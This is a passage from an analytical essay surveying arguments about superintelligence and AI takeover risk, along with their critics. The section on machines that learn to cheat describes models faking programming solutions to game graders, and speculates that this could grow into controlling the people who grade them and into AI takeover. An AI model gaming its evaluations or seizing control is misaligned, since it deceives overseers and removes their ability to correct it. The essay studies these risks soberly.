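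This argument avoids nearly all the disputed claims about machine goals. Kulveit and colleagues say that society could drift away from human interests even if each AI system followed its instructions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, involving many agents and no single decisive event.

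But AI would have to be more competitive than people in almost every role, from factory work to government and companionship. That is close to the breadth in Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, so this argument still depends on much of the same ability, though not on an extreme optimiser. People would also have to let it happen. Kulveit and colleagues reply that those who refuse to hand work to machines will lose out to those who agree, and that companies enriched by AI will use their money to influence politics and public opinion.

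In gradual scenarios, each change reinforces the next, and hardly anybody organises to stop it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks this leaves out half of what normally happens. He points out that people act on what they expect, as when customers who fear a bank will fail withdraw their money and so cause the failure. The expectation of very powerful AI could therefore provoke serious conflict before such AI exists. He calls this a "social singularity", and expects the future to branch or reverse instead of following one smooth path.

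He is probably right that people will resist, but resistance could fail, or could push a frightened government to automate its police and army sooner. Timing matters a great deal, because a general strike is a much weaker threat once the economy no longer runs on human labour.

### Knowledge that is dangerous in anyone's hands

In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) assumes superintelligence and asks what people would do with it. He argues that the power it confers could be ruinous whoever holds it, so whether machines escape control is not the fundamental issue. His argument relies on Bostrom's Vulnerable World hypothesis. In Nielsen's version, there may be a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap, easy to use and capable of ending humanity or killing more than 90 per cent of it.

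Nobody knows of such a recipe, but Nielsen discusses some candidates. One is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. Immune systems might fail to recognise them. Scientists who had been working towards mirror life publicly abandoned the research and explained the danger. Their restraint worked because few people had the necessary skills. Nielsen fears that superintelligent systems would find such recipes sooner and help less skilled people to follow them.

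Some people would want to cause a catastrophe. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific training, and its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted. Their attacks killed dozens of people and harmed thousands, far fewer than they had hoped.

The number of people with access matters as much as their intentions. Suppose each group with access to a recipe has a 1 in 10,000 chance of using it in any year. The chance that somebody uses it within a decade is about 1 per cent with ten groups and about 63 per cent with a thousand.

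Nielsen therefore doubts that obedient AI will make the world safe. He also thinks alignment research can increase the danger. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings shape a model's behaviour. It made ChatGPT polite enough to become hugely popular, and that success helped start a race towards superintelligence.

This argument does not require a machine with goals of its own, and it hardly requires superintelligence, since a system that excelled only at biology might be enough. Nielsen agrees that his underlying concern is scientific ingenuity put to destructive use. But he has to assume that a recipe for ruin exists and that defences against it would fail. He thinks the sceptics' best answer is that defence could work, because governments can control laboratory equipment and companies can screen orders for genetic material, with AI to help them.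 He expects this approach to work at first but doubts that institutions could keep up with superintelligence. The balance between attack and defence probably differs between technologies, since a company can sometimes repair its software within hours, whereas vaccinating a whole population takes months.

Müller and Cannon, who reject the standard argument, also grant that AI with purely instrumental intelligence could do great damage. Whether a superintelligence would reconsider its goal doesn't matter here, because such a machine can't reflect on its goal and so can't change it. But they hold that it also stays within the problem people give it. For the damage to become existential, people would have to extend the machine's reach, for example by connecting it to weapons or using it as a weapon.

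### Machines that learn to cheat

Paul Christiano helped invent the training method in Nielsen's example and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. Two months later he gave lectures in Toronto. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he said that an AI takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that a person trying to stop them would have no more effect than one individual opposing the US military.

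He worries, according to Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Suppose, for example, that a model can solve 70 out of 100 programming tasks. On the other 30, it can either admit failure and score nothing or fake a solution, and the grader accepts 80 per cent of the fakes. An honest model scores 70 and one that fakes scores 94 on average, so training will favour faking.

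A better grader helps less than we might expect. If it catches 90 per cent of the fakes, the dishonest model still scores 73. Developers also have to punish cheating. If the model loses a point for each fake the grader catches, its score falls to 46, but faking still raises the score if more than half the fakes get past the grader. A more capable model may be better at getting them past. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel 2026), Christiano says that better graders will help with the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting us control a superintelligence.

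Christiano points to a particular training process and a particular fault, which researchers can look for in existing models, so he doesn't need to count possible goals or claim that almost any goal is dangerous. The step from that fault to a takeover is uncertain, because a model might learn to fake programming results and never do anything worse, and Anthropic's experiments showed how much a model's conduct can vary with context. To expect a takeover, we have to suppose that the habit grows into something broader, such as a desire for high scores by any means. The argument then relies on instrumental convergence again, because an agent with that desire could secure its scores by controlling the people who grade it.

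He still uses the idea of superintelligence. He told Patel there was perhaps a one in three chance that developers would have it within a year unless they slowed down. In the same interview he described AI that is much better than people at almost everything, and he put the risk of a takeover over that year nearer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. These are one expert's judgements, and they depend on rapid progress continuing. But his account of the danger does not appeal to a theoretical limit. He uses superintelligence to mean very high ability, and he explains bad goals by how developers train machines.

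### A word for both a product and a danger

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable.

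The introduction to the Statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The definition covers ability and breadth but not goals. The introduction also lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to extinction. Someone persuaded by Kulveit and colleagues and someone persuaded by MIRI can therefore both sign the Statement.

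The wording is hard to turn into law. "All humans" could mean each person separately or everybody working together, which is a far higher standard. The definition also doesn't match every account of the danger. One of Carlsmith's APS systems could be superhuman at hacking and strategy but too weak elsewhere to count as superintelligent, so a company could build it without breaking the prohibition. The prohibition might also cover Drexler's collection of limited services. A regulator might do better to name the dangerous abilities, but a list of tests would make a less memorable public appeal.

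AI companies also use the word "superintelligence" for something they hope to sell. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded a company called Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Meta named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised a "personal superintelligence" that would help people achieve their own goals. Later that year Microsoft announced a team to work on "humanist superintelligence".

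Zuckerberg's phrase describes an assistant that serves its user's goals, whereas MIRI expects a superintelligence to pursue its own. A company's announcement that it will build superintelligence is therefore evidence of ambition, but it doesn't show that the company is trying to build the kind of agent described in the standard argument. The company could still build such an agent by accident, even if it describes its goal as a helpful assistant.

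### Why the idea might frighten us too much

The philosopher Stephen Cave argues in *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020) that the word "intelligence" has a history tied to domination. Colonial powers, defenders of male rule and scientific racists all used supposed differences in intelligence to justify governing others. Several pioneers of intelligence testing, including Lewis Terman, supported eugenics. Cave suggests that people who have learned to associate intelligence with the right to rule will naturally fear a machine more intelligent than they are.

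Cave's history is a good reason to distrust any argument that a machine would be in charge just because it was smarter. Carlsmith is also cautious about this step. He finds the common warning that AI could treat us as we treat chimpanzees "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much smarter than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. But Cave's history doesn't count against an argument that explains how a machine would gain power, for example by breaking into computer systems or taking over work that gives people influence. Carlsmith invites readers who dislike the word "intelligence" to replace it with a list of abilities.

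In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) think that films have made the danger too vivid. They borrow the idea of charisma from the sociologist Max Weber, who applied it to leaders whose followers treat them as having superhuman powers. Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, is a charismatic threat in this sense, but climate change is not. Conservation has a similar problem, since people care far more about the Siberian tiger than about the sandy blind mole-rat.

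Agar and Vilaça add that people have a "finite pool of worry", an idea they take from the psychologist Elke Weber, so too much fear of Skynet could leave too little worry for climate change. They distinguish evidence that a threat has grown from influences that only make it more frightening. After the television series *The Last of Us*, in which a fungus nearly wipes out humanity, some viewers wondered whether the same could happen to them. A study that showed related fungi infecting mice would be a reason to worry more about fungi, but a good drama is not.

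They accept that superintelligence is possible and explicitly decline to estimate how likely a hostile one is. Their argument therefore can't show that people worry too much, because that depends on the size of the risk. Their distinction also allows concern to grow for good reasons. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up and OpenAI's reports of misbehaving agents are the kind of evidence they ask for, although neither proves that a takeover is likely.

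Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for weak assumptions in 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, which they selected from a search of two databases in September 2024. Many compared machines with people or linked loss of control to consciousness, and one predicted that AI would develop motives once it became aware of its own mortality. Few discussed infrastructure, politics or the power of technology companies.

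The criticism about consciousness is fair to those papers but doesn't apply to Carlsmith, whose argument doesn't require machines to be conscious. As Bareis and colleagues acknowledge, books, blogs and other work without peer review dominate the debate, so their sample leaves out much of it. Kulveit and Nielsen, who published after the search, write at length about the social questions that Bareis and colleagues found missing.

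### Who gains, and does the warning distract?

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in *Noema*, O'Sullivan objects on political grounds. He observes that some of the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence are also building it. In his view, the warnings make company leaders seem indispensable, justify enormous investment and discourage democratic oversight. He argues that they also draw attention away from people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers under algorithmic surveillance. He notes that President Biden's executive order on AI mentioned civil rights and labour but placed its strongest obligations on developers of very large models.

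This explanation is partly hard to dispute, because a company that says its product could transform or destroy the world is also saying that it is extremely powerful, which investors may like to hear. But the explanation is a poor fit for some of the people who give these warnings. The signatories of the 2025 Statement want to prohibit the product. Christiano sits on an OpenAI board, yet *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes him as saying that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He also wants AI companies to pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. The executive order also placed its obligations on the companies that O'Sullivan says benefit from the story.

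The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction makes the public care less about AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three preregistered online experiments, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about immediate problems such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

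Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms. Participants were also considerably more worried about immediate harms than about existential risks. These results are good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, and they suggest that people can become more worried about one AI risk without becoming less worried about another.

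The experiments tested how the public reacts to headlines, but O'Sullivan is also concerned with governments and funding. A parliament has a limited number of days for debate, and a foundation that pays for research on extinction can't spend the same money on a study of workplace surveillance. Researchers would have to compare budgets and laws over several years to test that part of his claim. Agar and Vilaça's concern about climate change would need a separate test, since Hoes and Gilardi compared worries about AI with one another.

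Even if extinction warnings distract people, they could still be true. Tobacco companies had an interest in denying that smoking causes cancer, but the denial was false because of what smoke does to lungs. Some companies also have an interest in denying extinction risk, since a company that wants to avoid regulation may profit from saying that its models are safe.

Who benefits from a claim matters when we have to take somebody's word for it. If a company reports that an unreleased model is dangerously capable but lets nobody else examine it, the company's interest in seeming powerful is a reason to doubt the report. Carlsmith's argument doesn't require that kind of trust, because anyone can read his premises, replace his probabilities with their own and recalculate the overall risk.
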